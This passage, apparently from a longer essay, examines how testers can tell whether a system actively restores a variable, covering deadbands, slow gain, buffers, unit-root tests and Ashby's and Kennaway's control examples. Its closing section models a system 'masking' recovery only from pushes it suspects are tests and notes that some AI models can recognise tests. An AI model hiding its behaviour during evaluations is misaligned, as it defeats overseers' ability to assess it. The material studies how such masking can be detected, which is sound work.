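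The best width for the band depends on how heavily each correction is penalised. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty each time the controller takes a measurement and acts on it. For one drifting variable, the solution reduces to d⁴ = 6Kσ², where K is the penalty for a correction in the same units as squared deviation per step. Because of the fourth power, even a small penalty produces a noticeable deadband. If the penalty were 10,000 times smaller, the band in the example would shrink only from ±5 to ±0.5, which is still five ordinary steps on each side.

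This argument for waiting gets weaker as the number of variables grows. Thelander Andrén and colleagues show that with n drifting variables, correcting at fixed intervals leaves between 1 + 2/n and 3 times as much squared error as the best threshold rule. The lower figure applies when all the variables are equally noisy and important, so with ten of them the threshold rule's advantage can be as small as a factor of 1.2. The argument also assumes that checking takes few resources compared with correcting. Åström and Bernhardsson find that a system loses very little by checking at intervals, as long as it checks much more often than it corrects. But if each check took as many resources as a correction, a threshold rule would have little advantage.

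Stockroom managers use a similar rule. When stock falls to a low level s, the manager orders enough to bring it up to a high level S, and otherwise orders nothing. The rule balances the costs of ordering and of running out against the cost of holding too much stock. Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak introduced it in 1951 as the (S,s) model, and Caplin and Leahy (2010), in *Economic Theory and the World of Practice*, describe how it became a standard model in economics. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* (1963) shows that a rule of this form is best over an unlimited future if every order carries a fixed charge on top of the price per item, and if the other costs are convex, meaning roughly that each extra unit of surplus or shortage costs at least as much as the one before.

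Suppose a shop sells five lamps a day and restocks to 100 whenever it is down to 20. It has 90 lamps when a tester removes 30 of them. The shop does nothing for eight days and then places an order. Without the removal it would have placed that order after fourteen days, so its only response is to order 80 lamps six days early. The order follows the shop's usual rule, and a tester who didn't know the usual schedule would take it for a routine one.

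Firms that face a fixed cost whenever they buy or sell machinery also tend to wait and then make one large change. Baley and Blanco (2024) model an economy of such firms, where used machines sell for less than new ones. They find that this price gap doubles the persistence of fluctuations in the economy's total capital. Each firm corrects late and abruptly, but they act at different times, so the total changes gradually. The correction would look spread out to someone who saw only the total, even though every firm delayed.

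### Low gain

A low gain spreads the correction over many steps. The system with k = 0.01, which still carried 90% of a push after ten steps, takes 69 steps to undo half of it. It starts correcting immediately and never stops, but noise hides the recovery. Let σ now be the standard deviation of the noise in one step, and suppose that the tester pushes x by 10σ. The first correction is then 0.1σ, a tenth of the size of a typical random movement.

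A low gain also means that a push must be larger to stand out from the noise. With k = 0.5, the system corrects noise quickly, and its deviation when left alone has a standard deviation of about 1.2σ. With k = 0.01, noise accumulates and the standard deviation rises to about 7σ. A push of 10σ is more than eight times the standard deviation in the first system but only 1.4 times in the second. A tester who chooses the size of the push from the step-to-step changes in x will therefore push a low-gain system much too gently.

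### How many runs a tester needs

Distinguishing k = 0.01 from k = 0 in this test takes many runs. Suppose the tester does N independent runs, each time setting x to exactly 10σ, waiting a fixed number of steps and recording only the final value, and then averages the N values. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a return when there is none (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting the return if k is 0.01 (the power).

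Take σ = 1 to keep the figures simple. After n steps:

- If k = 0, the final value averages 10, with standard deviation s₀ = √n.
- If k = 0.01, it averages 10 × 0.99ⁿ, with standard deviation s₁ = √[(1 − 0.99²ⁿ)/(1 − 0.99²)].

Averaging N runs divides both standard deviations by √N. To keep false alarms down to 5%, the tester reports a return only if the average is more than 1.645 × s₀/√N below 10. To reach 80% power, the true average under k = 0.01 has to lie a further 0.842 × s₁/√N below that line. The gap between the two averages, D, must therefore equal the sum of these distances, which gives

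N = [(1.645 × s₀ + 0.842 × s₁) / D]²

For a 10-step window, D = 10 − 9.04 = 0.96, s₀ = 3.16 and s₁ = 3.02. The numerator is 5.20 + 2.55 = 7.75. Dividing it by D (0.956 before rounding) gives 8.10, whose square is 65.6, so the tester needs about 66 runs. The same steps for longer windows give the other rows of this table.

| Steps watched | Average final value, k = 0 | Average final value, k = 0.01 | s₀ | s₁ | Runs needed |
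|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.04 | 3.16 | 3.02 | about 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.66 | 10.0 | 6.60 | about 12 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.07 | 22.4 | 7.09 | about 19 |

Watching for longer at first reduces the number of runs the tester needs, but the number has risen again by 500 steps. By then the system with k = 0.01 has returned almost completely, but the system with k = 0 has wandered so far at random that its final values are often near zero too. The best window for this test is around 160 steps, which still requires 11 or 12 runs.

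After 500 steps, the tester can do better by looking at the scatter as well as the average. Final values from a system with no gain have a standard deviation of 22, compared with 7 for the other system. If the tester knows that the target is zero, four runs are enough to tell the systems apart by how closely their final values cluster around it. Over 10 steps, the scatter is nearly the same for both systems, so measuring it doesn't help. By a similar calculation, recording every step instead of only the last one reduces the number of runs needed by about one out of 66 over 10 steps, and from twelve to about nine over 100 steps.

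The short window takes 66 pushes and 660 steps of watching, and the 100-step window takes 12 pushes and 1,200 steps. A biologist who has to disturb a live animal with each push would probably prefer the longer window, while someone paying for computer time might prefer the short one because it takes fewer steps in total.

Again, pushing harder is the simplest improvement. A push of 100σ makes D ten times as large and leaves the noise unchanged, so the number of runs falls by a factor of 100 and a single 10-step run is enough. This assumes that the model is linear, with the same gain at every distance. Real systems often correct large deviations differently from small ones, as a system with a deadband does, and a large enough push can take a system out of its basin. If the gain varies with distance, a quick return from 100σ is poor evidence of what the system does at 10σ. The calculation also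 assumes that the tester knows the size of the noise and that earlier pushes don't affect later runs. The second assumption would be false of any system that learns.

### Unit-root tests

Economists also need to know whether a series such as national output returns to a mean, or to a steady trend, after it has moved away, and they usually can't perturb it to find out. If the carried-over fraction in the one-variable model, 1 − k, is exactly 1, the series has a unit root, and shocks to it never fade. The best-known test, by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, checks whether the series tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. It assumes there is no such tendency and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong enough.

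Economists have known for decades that these tests often miss a return that is there. Kapetanios and Shin (2002) measured this in *Unit Root Tests in Three-Regime SETAR Models* by simulating series with known behaviour. Each series drifted freely inside a band around zero and lost 10% of its deviation per step outside it, with noise of standard deviation 1. With a band of only ±0.15, which makes almost no difference, the Dickey–Fuller test detected the return in 88% of 200-step series but only 33% of 100-step series. A gain of 10% is not especially low, since it halves a deviation in less than seven steps.

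Much of this failure comes from not knowing the target. In the figures above, the test had to estimate the resting value from the same data. When Kapetanios and Shin ran the test on 100-step series with the resting value known to be zero, it detected the return 79% of the time instead of 33%. In a perturbation test, the push also makes the return easier to detect. With the same 10% gain, a known target and a push of 10σ, the method of the previous section has a 73% chance of detecting the return in a single ten-step run, which is close to the 79% reached over 100 steps without a push.

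A deadband makes recovery harder to detect. Pippenger and Goering (1993), in *A Note on the Empirical Power of Unit Root Tests under Threshold Processes*, found that unit-root tests lose much of their power when transaction costs create a band within which nobody corrects a difference. In simulations by Kapetanios and Shin, widening the band from ±0.15 to ±3.9 reduced the detection rate from 88% to 35% for 200-step series with an unknown mean, and from 33% to 14% for 100-step series, which is not much above the test's false-alarm rate of about 5%.

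Even with the widest band, these series spent at least 10% of the time above it and at least 10% below it, so they were being pulled back for at least a fifth of the record. The Dickey–Fuller test misses much of this because it fits one gain to the whole series, and the long stretches without correction dilute the effect of the short stretches with it.

Kapetanios and Shin designed a test that allows for a band of unknown width. With the widest band and 200 steps, their preferred version detected the return 66% of the time, compared with 35% for Dickey–Fuller. With the narrowest band it did slightly worse than Dickey–Fuller, 83% against 88%, because there was almost no band to allow for. A tester who correctly guesses the form of the masking can therefore recover much of the lost power. With the widest band and only 100 steps, however, the new test still detected the return just 25% of the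 time.

### Slow return and no return

Better tests can't remove the difficulty entirely, because for any number of runs a tester can carry out, some gain is small enough to escape detection. With a gain of k = 0.0001, for example, about 95% of a push remains after 500 steps. By the formula above, a tester using the average final value from 500-step runs would need nearly 13,000 runs to distinguish this slow return from no return.

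In *A critique of the application of unit root tests*, Cochrane (1991) proved a more general version of this. Any series with a unit root is the sum of two parts, one that returns to a steady path and one that is a random walk. The random walk can be arbitrarily small. So for any series that returns, there is another that does not return but behaves almost identically over a finite record, and vice versa. Any test on such a record, not only a unit-root test, will therefore give nearly the same result for both series.

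A short test can also make a system look as if it has a fixed target when it has none. For example, a system might correct half of its deviation from its target at each step, while the target drifts at random by 0.01 per step. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the target moves by about 0.1 in 100 steps, too little for a tester to notice. After every push, the system would seem to return quickly to a fixed point. After a million steps, the target would have moved by about 10, and the system would have moved with it.

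Cochrane measures the difference by how far a shock of one unit changes the forecast for the distant future. This figure is 0 for a series that always comes back and 1 for a pure random walk. It can also lie in between, since a system might undo 99% of a push quickly and never undo the last 1%. Only the very long-run behaviour of a series gives information about the figure. For some borderline economic series, including national output, Cochrane thought a plausible estimate would need to use changes over at least five or ten years.

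Being unable to distinguish a number from values close to it is usually not a problem. Cochrane's example is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. It rarely matters whether this is −1.0 or −0.99. A unit root seems different because theories sometimes depend on whether the root is exactly one. In one theory he mentions, the ratio of share prices to dividends has a unit root if and only if the market is in a bubble. The same problem can arise with goals. Under a definition with no time limit, a system with k = 0.0001 tends towards its target and a system with k = 0 does not, although the two behave almost identically for the first few hundred steps.

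Cochrane argues that the only solution is to restrict the possibilities in advance, and that every unit-root test already does so in some way. For a perturbation test, this means naming the smallest gain that would matter. If 66 ten-step runs with a push of 10σ show no significant fall, the tester has fairly good evidence against a gain of 0.01 or more and almost none against a gain of 0.0001. That threshold should depend on how long the system will run. A gain of 0.0001 is negligible over a thousand steps, but over 50,000 it will undo more than 99% of the push.

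A tester can also avoid the yes-or-no question by estimating a range of persistence. Stock (1991), in *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in macroeconomic time series*, calculated the range consistent with each of fourteen historical series, arguing that such a range could be more useful than a unit-root test alone. Suppose that a tester pushes a system by 10σ and finds it at 9σ ten steps later. At the usual 95% level, this result is consistent with every gain from zero up to about 0.08, even though it looks like a failure to recover. A system with a gain of 0.08 gets rid of half its deviation in just over eight steps.

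## Mathematical models of slack that absorbs the push

In pre-absorption, something absorbs most of the push before it reaches x, so there is little to correct even when the gain k is large. Several arrangements can do this, and they differ in where else the push has a detectable effect.

### Shells and fencers

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), regarded an uninformative record as the mark of a good regulator. His book *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a buyer choosing between two heated water-baths after testing each for a day against similar disturbances. The temperature of one bath rises and falls with the disturbances, while the temperature of the other barely changes. The second bath is better because it stays steady, which is also why the buyer can't tell from its record what happened during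 the day.

The better bath is harder to test by perturbation. Its temperature hardly leaves the target, so a tester would see no recovery.

Ashby contrasts two ways a measurement can stay flat when a system is disturbed. One is a passive block, such as a tortoise's shell, a tree's bark or a human skull, which reduces a blow to almost nothing without responding to it. The other is an active defence, such as that of a fencer who wears no armour but watches his opponent and parries. If he parries well, his blood volume stays within normal limits. A tester who measured only blood volume couldn't tell him from a man in armour, but one who also watched his sword arm could.

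Many systems combine the two. Ashby models regulation as a game in which a disturbance selects a row of a table, the regulator sees the row and selects a column, and the letter where they meet is the outcome. One of his tables has five disturbances and four moves, α to δ. If the regulator's target is outcome a, these are the moves that achieve it:

| Disturbance | Moves that give outcome a |
|---|---|
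| 1 | γ or δ |
| 2 | α or γ |
| 3 | β, γ or δ |
| 4 | γ only |
| 5 | β only |

Playing γ works against the first four disturbances, and only the fifth requires a different move, β. A regulator that plays γ whenever it works will therefore make the same move and get the same outcome against all four, exactly as a mechanism jammed at γ would. A tester who never tries the fifth disturbance can't tell the regulator from the jammed mechanism.

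Ashby also proved a limit on what any regulator can achieve, called the law of requisite variety. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same move, a regulator with c moves that faces r disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below r/c. With 12 disturbances and 3 moves, at least 4 outcomes remain. Passive protection lowers this limit. If each move gives the same outcome for k different disturbances, the limit becomes r/(kc), so with k = 4 the same regulator could hold the outcome constant.

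A regulator with 12 moves and no protection could do equally well, and so could a shell with k = 12 that makes only one "move". Because the limit depends on the product kc, we can't tell from counting outcomes how much of the steadiness comes from protection and how much from action.

### Acting on the cause

The regulator in Ashby's game gets information about the disturbance before the outcome occurs, like a mouse that sees a cat and reaches its hole in time. A thermostat in a water-bath, by contrast, gets no information about a cold flask until the water starts to cool. Ashby calls this an error-controlled regulator and argues that it can never be perfect. All its information about disturbances comes through the error, so the better it removes the error, the less information it gets. In practice it works because small errors give it enough information to prevent large ones.

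The one-variable model can include both kinds of regulator. Let d(t) be the push at step t, and let f be the fraction of it that the system cancels as it arrives:

x(t+1) = (1 − k) · x(t) + (1 − f) · d(t) + noise

The whole push reaches x when f = 0, and the system then removes it at a rate that depends on k. If f = 1, none of the push reaches x, so the tester learns nothing about k.

The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. If f is 0.98, a push of 20 moves x by only 0.4. With noise of standard deviation 1 and k = 0.5, a tester who knew the resting value would need about 52 runs to detect that displacement, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. Measuring how fast the displacement disappears would take more runs.

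In *When causation does not imply correlation*, the computer scientist Richard Kennaway (2015) argues that a control system must sense the variable it controls. He calls it a common naive idea that control systems work by sensing disturbances and calculating the action that will offset them. A system that relied only on this method would not oppose disturbances it failed to sense, or the effects of mistakes in its model of its surroundings. In one of his examples, an error in measuring a disturbance would send the variable steadily further from its target. Kennaway accepts that sensing disturbances can improve a controller that also senses the variable.

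Ashby's regulator faces a known list of disturbances with known effects, while Kennaway's has to cope with anything that might affect the variable. A real system is likely to need both methods. A cyclist leans before a corner and hardly wobbles, but she wobbles and recovers after hitting a pothole she didn't see. A tester who used only corners would find no recovery. This resembles selective masking, except that the cyclist's response depends on whether she sees the disturbance coming, not on whether she is being tested.

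An error-controlled system can also look perfect if the tester's instrument is slow. Kennaway's simplest controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the error, so after a sudden, lasting push, the output keeps changing until the variable is back at its set value. With the gain he uses, 100 per second, 99% of the displacement is gone in about 0.05 seconds. The controller needed an error, as Ashby said, but a tester who takes one reading per second would probably miss it.

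### A tank and a reserve

A stock can absorb a push without any forecast of it. Suppose waste water flows from a factory through a tank to a treatment plant, which works badly if the flow changes suddenly. The inflow to the tank jumps by q litres a minute and stays at the new rate. The outflow must eventually rise by the same amount or the tank will overflow, but it can rise gradually while the tank fills.

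If the outflow rises at a constant rate r, it catches up after q/r minutes. During that time the gap between inflow and outflow shrinks steadily from q to zero, so the tank gains half of q × q/r, or q²/(2r) litres. This has to fit into the spare volume V, which means that r must be at least

q²/(2V)

With q = 10 litres a minute and V = 500 litres, the outflow needs to rise by only 0.1 litres a minute each minute, and the response takes 100 minutes. Doubling the spare volume halves the rate and doubles the time. This steady rise has the lowest maximum rate that avoids overflow, because any outflow that never rises faster than r leaves at least as much water in the tank.

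Engineers call this averaging level control. It lets the tank's level vary within limits so that the outflow to the treatment plant can change slowly. A conventional level controller would hold the level fixed and pass each change in the inflow straight on to the plant.

Suppose a tester watches the outflow for ten minutes after the jump. By the end, the outflow has risen by 1 litre a minute, which is easy to miss if it normally varies by 2. Meanwhile the tank has gained 95 litres, nearly a fifth of its spare volume. A gauge on the tank would show the effect of the jump much more clearly than a meter on the outlet pipe.

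The outflow responds faster to larger pushes. It takes 2V/q to catch up, so after a jump of 20 litres a minute it catches up in 50 minutes, rising four times as fast as it would after a jump half that size. In the one-variable model, by contrast, the effect of a push halves in the same time whatever the size of the push.

The controller needs the value of q from the start to produce the slowest possible rise. A simpler controller needs to measure only the volume in the tank, and sets the outflow in proportion to it. For the tank to end up just full after a jump of q, each extra litre in it must add q/V to the outflow. The tank gains q litres a minute at first, so the outflow starts rising at q²/V, or 0.2 litres a minute each minute in the example. Controlling the outflow without knowing the size of the push therefore only doubles the fastest rate at which the outflow has to change.

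When the outflow catches up, the tank is full and has no room for another jump. The outflow then has to exceed the inflow until the tank regains its 500 litres of spare volume. At an excess of 0.5 litres a minute, this would take about 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. The system still corrects, but much of the correction happens in the tank, after the tester has probably stopped watching the pipe. Pre-absorption often delays and spreads out the correction like this, and the stock recovers late and gradually.

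The spacing of pushes matters as well as their size. For example, a reserve might hold up to 100 units and gain 1 unit per step when it isn't full. Each push takes 8 units, and the watched variable moves only if the reserve can't supply them all. If the pushes come every 4 steps, the reserve regains 4 units between pushes, for a net loss of 4 per push. For the first 25 pushes, it holds 100 − 4(n − 1) units just before push n. Push 24 takes the last 8 units. The reserve has only 4 units by push 25, so the variable moves by 4 units then and at every later push.

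If the pushes come every 8 steps, the reserve always refills before the next one and the variable never moves. With a push every 7 steps, the first visible deviation comes at push 94. A tester who stopped after 20 pushes would see no deviation at either interval.

Repeating a test helps much less with the reserve than with a low gain, which produces a slight movement in every run. The first 24 pushes do not move the variable at all while the reserve absorbs them, so averaging the measurements doesn't help, however precise the instrument is. A single reading of the reserve after the first push would show 92.

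### Changing the terrain in advance

A designer can also arrange a system's surroundings so that disturbances need less correction. *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems* (Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke, 2022) quotes Herbert Simon's remark that mechanisation has more often worked by "replacing rough terrain with a smooth environment" than by imitating human flexibility. On an assembly line, guide rails straighten the parts before they reach a machine, so watching the machine wouldn't show whether it could handle a crooked one.

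Blumenthal and Reddy (2026) model this kind of preparation mathematically in *Self-organized robustness in mean-field interacting systems*. They consider a large population of units, such as the cells of a tissue. Each unit's state moves at random over a landscape of valleys, and the aim is to have a certain share of the population in each valley. Disturbances arrive at random times and rearrange the population. The units release signals that depend on their states, and all of them respond to the pooled signal, which can change the landscape, for instance by lowering the barrier between two valleys.

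The model has two levels of optimisation:

- The inner level takes the landscape and the signals as given and finds the best feedback. It minimises a running cost made up of the population's distance from the target mix and the square of the feedback's strength.
- The outer level chooses the signals, and the landscape as it would be without feedback, to minimise the average of that cost over the disturbances the system is likely to meet.

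When disturbances come in quick succession, the best design changes the underlying landscape by adding intermediate states that connect its valleys. The paper calls these reservoir states.

This falls short of pre-absorption because every disturbance in the model displaces the population, and the design aims to bring it back sooner. But a tester could still look for control in the wrong place. In most of the paper, the landscape alone would eventually restore the target mix, and feedback only speeds this up. Someone who blocked the signals and still saw the population return might conclude that nothing had been controlling it, even though part of the control was in the landscape before the test began.

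### What protection does to the thing behind it

Protection can also change what it protects. Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, modelled a receptor in a cell that has to respond to the right molecule and ignore the wrong ones. It has two ways of avoiding mistakes. It can become better at distinguishing the molecules, by an amount δ, or it can wait for a time τ before sending a signal, during which the wrong molecules are more likely to fall off. Frank treats the first as the receptor's direct ability and the second as a buffer. The receptor's fitness is

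w = e^(−cδ) · e^(−τ) · (1 − b · e^(−(1+δ)τ))

Here c is the penalty for better discrimination, and b measures how much harm the wrong molecules do. The middle term accounts for the correct signals that waiting also loses.

When c is 0.1 and b is 1, fitness is highest with δ at about 3.0 and the delay τ at about 0.40. If b rises tenfold and the delay can't change, the best δ is about 8.7. If both can change, the delay lengthens to about 0.66 and the best δ is only 5.6. The receptor then discriminates better than before, but much less well than it would have without the longer delay. Frank calls such a shortfall maladaptation and compares it to the effect of glasses, which could worsen natural eyesight over evolutionary time even if people wearing them saw better than before.

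The main cause is that, with a buffer, a component that uses fewer resources is good enough. Frank adds that harmful mutations accumulate when selection is weaker, but he expects this to matter less.

If the same holds for recovery, a large reserve might gradually weaken the system's ability to correct anything the reserve doesn't cover. A system that began as a masked optimiser could end up relying on its reserve alone. This extends the model beyond Frank's example, which concerns discrimination rather than correction. It also applies most naturally to evolving populations, since an individual baker with a full storeroom would still know how to order flour. Still, a tester who gets past a buffer and finds only weak correction shouldn't assume that it was always weak.

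### Erased correlations

Someone who can't push a system may try to work out from records which variables affect which. Many methods for this assume Faithfulness, which Kennaway sums up as "no causation without correlation". People who make this assumption accept that two effects could cancel by coincidence, but consider it too unlikely to matter. Kennaway objects that control systems routinely cancel effects, because that is their function.

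He simulated his simplest controller for 1,000 seconds while a disturbance varied smoothly and at random. The controlled variable was the sum of the disturbance and the controller's output, and the controller sensed only the controlled variable. These were the correlations:

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
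| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 were too small to distinguish from zero. An observer who relied on these figures would connect the disturbance directly to the output and leave out the controlled variable, even though the disturbance affects the output only through that variable.

The first figure has a mathematical explanation. The output changes at a rate proportional to the error, and over a long record a bounded variable is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. The output is therefore uncorrelated with the error, and neither a longer record nor a small change to the controller's settings would change that.

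An observer with a complete record of the disturbance could calculate the controlled variable, because it is always the sum of the output and the disturbance. But Kennaway found that when the observer could measure only 90% of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between the calculated and actual values fell from 1 to 0.13. The unmeasured part of the disturbance was several times larger than the variation that the controller left in the variable.

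Economists know the problem as Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) judged that the US central bank had a poor record of keeping prices stable in its first seven decades but had done much better since. The economist Nick Rowe illustrated the problem with a driving example in a blog post quoted by The American Prospect. A passenger who knows nothing about driving watches someone try to keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The accelerator pedal moves and the road rises and falls, but the speed stays the same. In a passage that Durusau reproduces, Rowe says that if the driver does this properly, speed has zero correlation with either the pedal or the hills. The passenger might conclude that neither affects the car's speed. Similarly, a central bank that kept inflation steady could seem to have no influence on it.

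Rowe's driver sees the hills, while Kennaway's controller senses only its own error, but the resulting correlations are much the same. In both cases, the steady variable alone is poor evidence of goal-directedness, because a car with a jammed pedal on a flat road also keeps a constant speed. The driver's control is visible in the pedal, which goes down on the hills, so that the corrective output follows the disturbance.

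A steady sideways force on a passive object, such as a ball in a bowl, moves it slightly off centre and holds it there, with a displacement proportional to the force. A nail holding something in place is an extreme case, with a displacement too small to notice. Kennaway's simplest controller leaves no lasting displacement, so a precise enough instrument could distinguish it from a nail. This test fails for a controller whose output is proportional to the error, because some error must remain to sustain the output. If its gain is 100, a steady push of 5 leaves a displacement of only 0.05 but produces an output of 5, so a tester would do better to look for the output.

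Even then, the tester has to find out what the output responds to. In Kennaway's example, a candle is placed next to a room thermostat. The candle warms the thermostat, so the furnace reduces its output and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might spend a long time searching the furnace for a sensor that detects candles.

### The capped bottle

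If a variable stays steady without any corrective output, an inert object might be holding it steady. Filan uses such an object in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* to criticise a common definition of optimisation. According to the definition, a system optimises something to the extent that the thing does much better than it would if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle's lid meets this condition, because without it the water would evaporate or spill. But the lid isn't optimising anything, because it is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

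Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, admits that it isn't decisive, because one could refuse to call something an optimiser if a simpler description, such as "rigid object of a certain shape", fits it just as well. He therefore adds the example of his liver, which is too complicated to have such a simple description. His bank balance is far higher than it would be if his liver stopped working, since he would then die and earn nothing, but it would be odd to say that his liver optimises his bank balance.

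Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* points out that the definition also leaves out some real optimisers. A shop assistant who keeps the shelves full is pursuing a goal, even if removing her would make no difference to the shelves because a colleague would take over and do equally well.

Flint's definition handles the bottle better, because spilled water has no tendency to return to it. *Defining optimization*, a guide to the open problems in this area, still lists the cap as a difficult case, because such a small change confines the water to so few states.

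To a tester, a well-protected optimiser looks like the capped bottle as long as the protection holds. A reader of Filan's post imagined a super-intelligent bottle cap, determined to stay on and equipped with manufacturing arms. Knocking the bottle over would not distinguish it from an ordinary cap, but it would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances, including when someone was trying hard to remove it. Another reader suggested requiring an optimiser to sense something, to have at least two possible actions, and to connect what it senses to what it does in a way that tends to improve some outcome. An ordinary cap has no sensor and can do only one thing. The suggestion seems right about the cap, but applying it means looking inside the system or finding a push that makes it act, and masking may have prevented the tester from finding such a push.

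Knowing who made the protection doesn't settle the matter either. A designer with a goal made Filan's lid, but the lid itself does not have that goal. Protection can also arise without foresight. The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided towards an outcome by predictions from behaviour selected for achieving it. The baker's extra flour is an example of the first, and the tortoise's shell is an example of the second. If a new predator arrived, a lineage of tortoises might evolve thicker shells over thousands of years. That would look like recovery, but a test on one tortoise would not detect it.

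The more important question is whether anything would restore the protection if it failed. A tester can find out by damaging the protection and leaving the protected variable alone. A hole drilled in the bottle cap stays there, but beavers repair a breached dam, often before the pond has fallen far. Like the cap, the dam by itself is a protective shell and not an optimiser, but the dam and the beavers together tend to keep the pond deep.

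That tendency can disappear while the protection remains. Suppose two towns build identical sea walls, and then one keeps its engineers while the other dismisses them. Both towns will stay dry for years. When the walls eventually crack, the first town will repair its wall, but the second will flood because it has no engineers to do the work. A tester who looks only at the streets before the walls crack will reach the same verdict on both towns, and will be wrong only about the first.

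## What masking costs and what it cannot hide

Masking usually has some disadvantage for the system doing it. The town that keeps its engineers pays their wages even in years when the wall doesn't crack. A system that corrects late or gradually stays away from its target for longer, and one that relies on slack has to use resources to maintain it. If the disadvantage is large, a tester has some reason to think that a system with nothing to gain from masking isn't doing it.

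### The price of slow correction

Suppose that each step away from the target does harm in proportion to the square of the deviation, so that a deviation of 2 is four times as bad as a deviation of 1. In the one-variable model without noise, a push of size d leaves deviations of d, (1 − k)d, (1 − k)²d and so on. The squares of these add up to

d² / (1 − (1 − k)²)

With k = 0.5 the total is 1.33d², and with k = 0.01 it is 50.25d², nearly 38 times as much. If the harm were proportional to the deviation itself, the totals would be 2d and 100d.

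A low gain also corrects noise slowly, and each step's noise acts as a small push. If the noise has standard deviation σ, it adds an average loss of 50.25σ² per step at the lower gain and 1.33σ² at the higher one. At the same gain, a push of 10σ adds as much loss as 100 steps of noise. So a system that kept its gain at 0.01 just to mask its recovery from one such push would incur the same extra loss again from noise for every 100 steps it kept the gain low.

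A system can avoid that loss by delaying its correction, if it corrects normally the rest of the time. Leaving noise aside, waiting m steps and then correcting with k = 0.5 adds m·d² to the loss from correcting at once. The total loss is 11.33d² when the system outlasts a 10-step test window and 101.33d² when it outlasts a 100-step window.

Slack has a cost even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose keeping a reserve costs c per unit per step and a push of size d arrives every n steps. A reserve of d units then costs cdn between pushes and saves a fast-correcting system 1.33d² per push, so it is worth keeping if c is below 1.33d/n, assuming that refilling it costs nothing and finishes before the next push. With a push of 20 units every 1,000 steps, the limit is about 0.027 per unit per step. Below that limit, the system is better off with the reserve whether or not anyone tests it, so the masking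 has no net cost.

A low gain can also be worthwhile if corrections take effort. Suppose that each correction carries a penalty of r times its square, and that the total loss is this penalty plus the harm from the deviation. The gain with the lowest total loss then satisfies r = (1 − k)/k². A gain of 0.5 is best when r is 2, but a gain of 0.01 is best only when r is 9,900. If r is 2, a gain of 0.01 gives a total loss of about 50.3d² for each push, compared with 2d² for a gain of 0.5. So if a tester knows roughly how much effort a correction takes, they can work out what gain would suit the system. A gain far below that might be due to masking, but it might equally be due to bad design or a wrong guess about the target.

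Slow correction has little downside for a system whose deviation counts only at a deadline. With a gain of 0.01 and a deadline at step 1,000, about 0.004% of a push at step 0 is left at the deadline. Noise from the last few hundred steps would still matter, but the system can correct for it by raising its gain to 0.5 for the last ten steps. The downside of slow correction is therefore evidence against masking only if the tester has reason to believe that the system's goal is to maintain a state over time.

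### Masking only the tests

A system can avoid most of the loss from masking if it masks its recovery only from pushes it takes to be tests. Suppose a supplier sometimes holds back a café's coffee delivery to find out how much the café needs it. If the café pays a courier to bring more the same day, the supplier learns that the need is great and raises the price. The café could hide its need by running out for a day and losing some sales. But most missed deliveries are accidents, and if the café also runs out after those, it loses sales for no benefit.

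Let p be the share of missed deliveries that are tests. The café suspects a test with probability h when there is one, and with probability f when the delivery went astray by accident. Being exposed by a test costs it V, and hiding its need costs it C each time. Of all missed deliveries, a share ph are tests that the café recognises and a share (1 − p)f are accidents that it mistakes for tests. It pays C for both but saves V only on the real tests, so masking pays when

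phV > (ph + (1 − p)f)C

Suppose p = 0.01, V = £100 and C = £2. If the café can't tell tests from accidents, it has to hide its need every time, so h and f are both 1. It then saves £1 per missed delivery on average but loses £2, so masking isn't worth it. If it recognises 90% of tests and wrongly suspects 5% of accidents, it saves 90p and loses about 12p. About 85% of the missed deliveries it masks are still accidents, but there are few enough of them that masking is worthwhile.

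In simpler terms, masking is worthwhile when the share of suspected tests that are real exceeds C/V, which is 2% here. That share is 1% if the café can't tell when it is being tested, and about 15% with the better detector.

The supplier therefore doesn't have to make its tests perfectly lifelike. With these figures, masking is worthwhile for the café only if a test is at least about twice as likely as an accident to arouse suspicion. A test that copies the size, timing and circumstances of ordinary disturbances may fall below that threshold. Testing less often also helps. If only one missed delivery in a thousand were a test, a test would have to be more than twenty times as likely as an accident to arouse suspicion for masking to be worthwhile. But if more than 2% were tests, the café would do best to hide its need every time, even with no idea which missed deliveries were tests.

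These sums count each exposure as a separate loss, but a supplier may need to catch the café only once. Suppose the café loses £100 the first time a test exposes it and nothing after that. If it suspects each test independently, its chance of getting through n tests unexposed is 0.9ⁿ. There are 99 accidents for every test, and masking costs £11.70 per hundred missed deliveries. Over five tests, the café saves £59.05 on average and pays £58.50. Over six, it saves £53.14 and pays £70.20, so masking every suspected test loses money.

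Selective masking also leaves a pattern in the records. The café calls a courier after 95% of accidents but after only 10% of tests. A supplier that knows about its own van breakdowns can compare how the café responds to those and to tests, and ten of each would probably be enough to show the difference. The difference could still be innocent if, for example, the supplier ran its tests on quiet days when the café needed less coffee.

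For most systems V is zero, so they gain nothing from selective masking. A thermostat, for example, loses nothing when someone discovers its set temperature. Some AI models can tell tests from ordinary use, which would make h larger than f, but selective masking would benefit them only if they also had something to lose by being exposed.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

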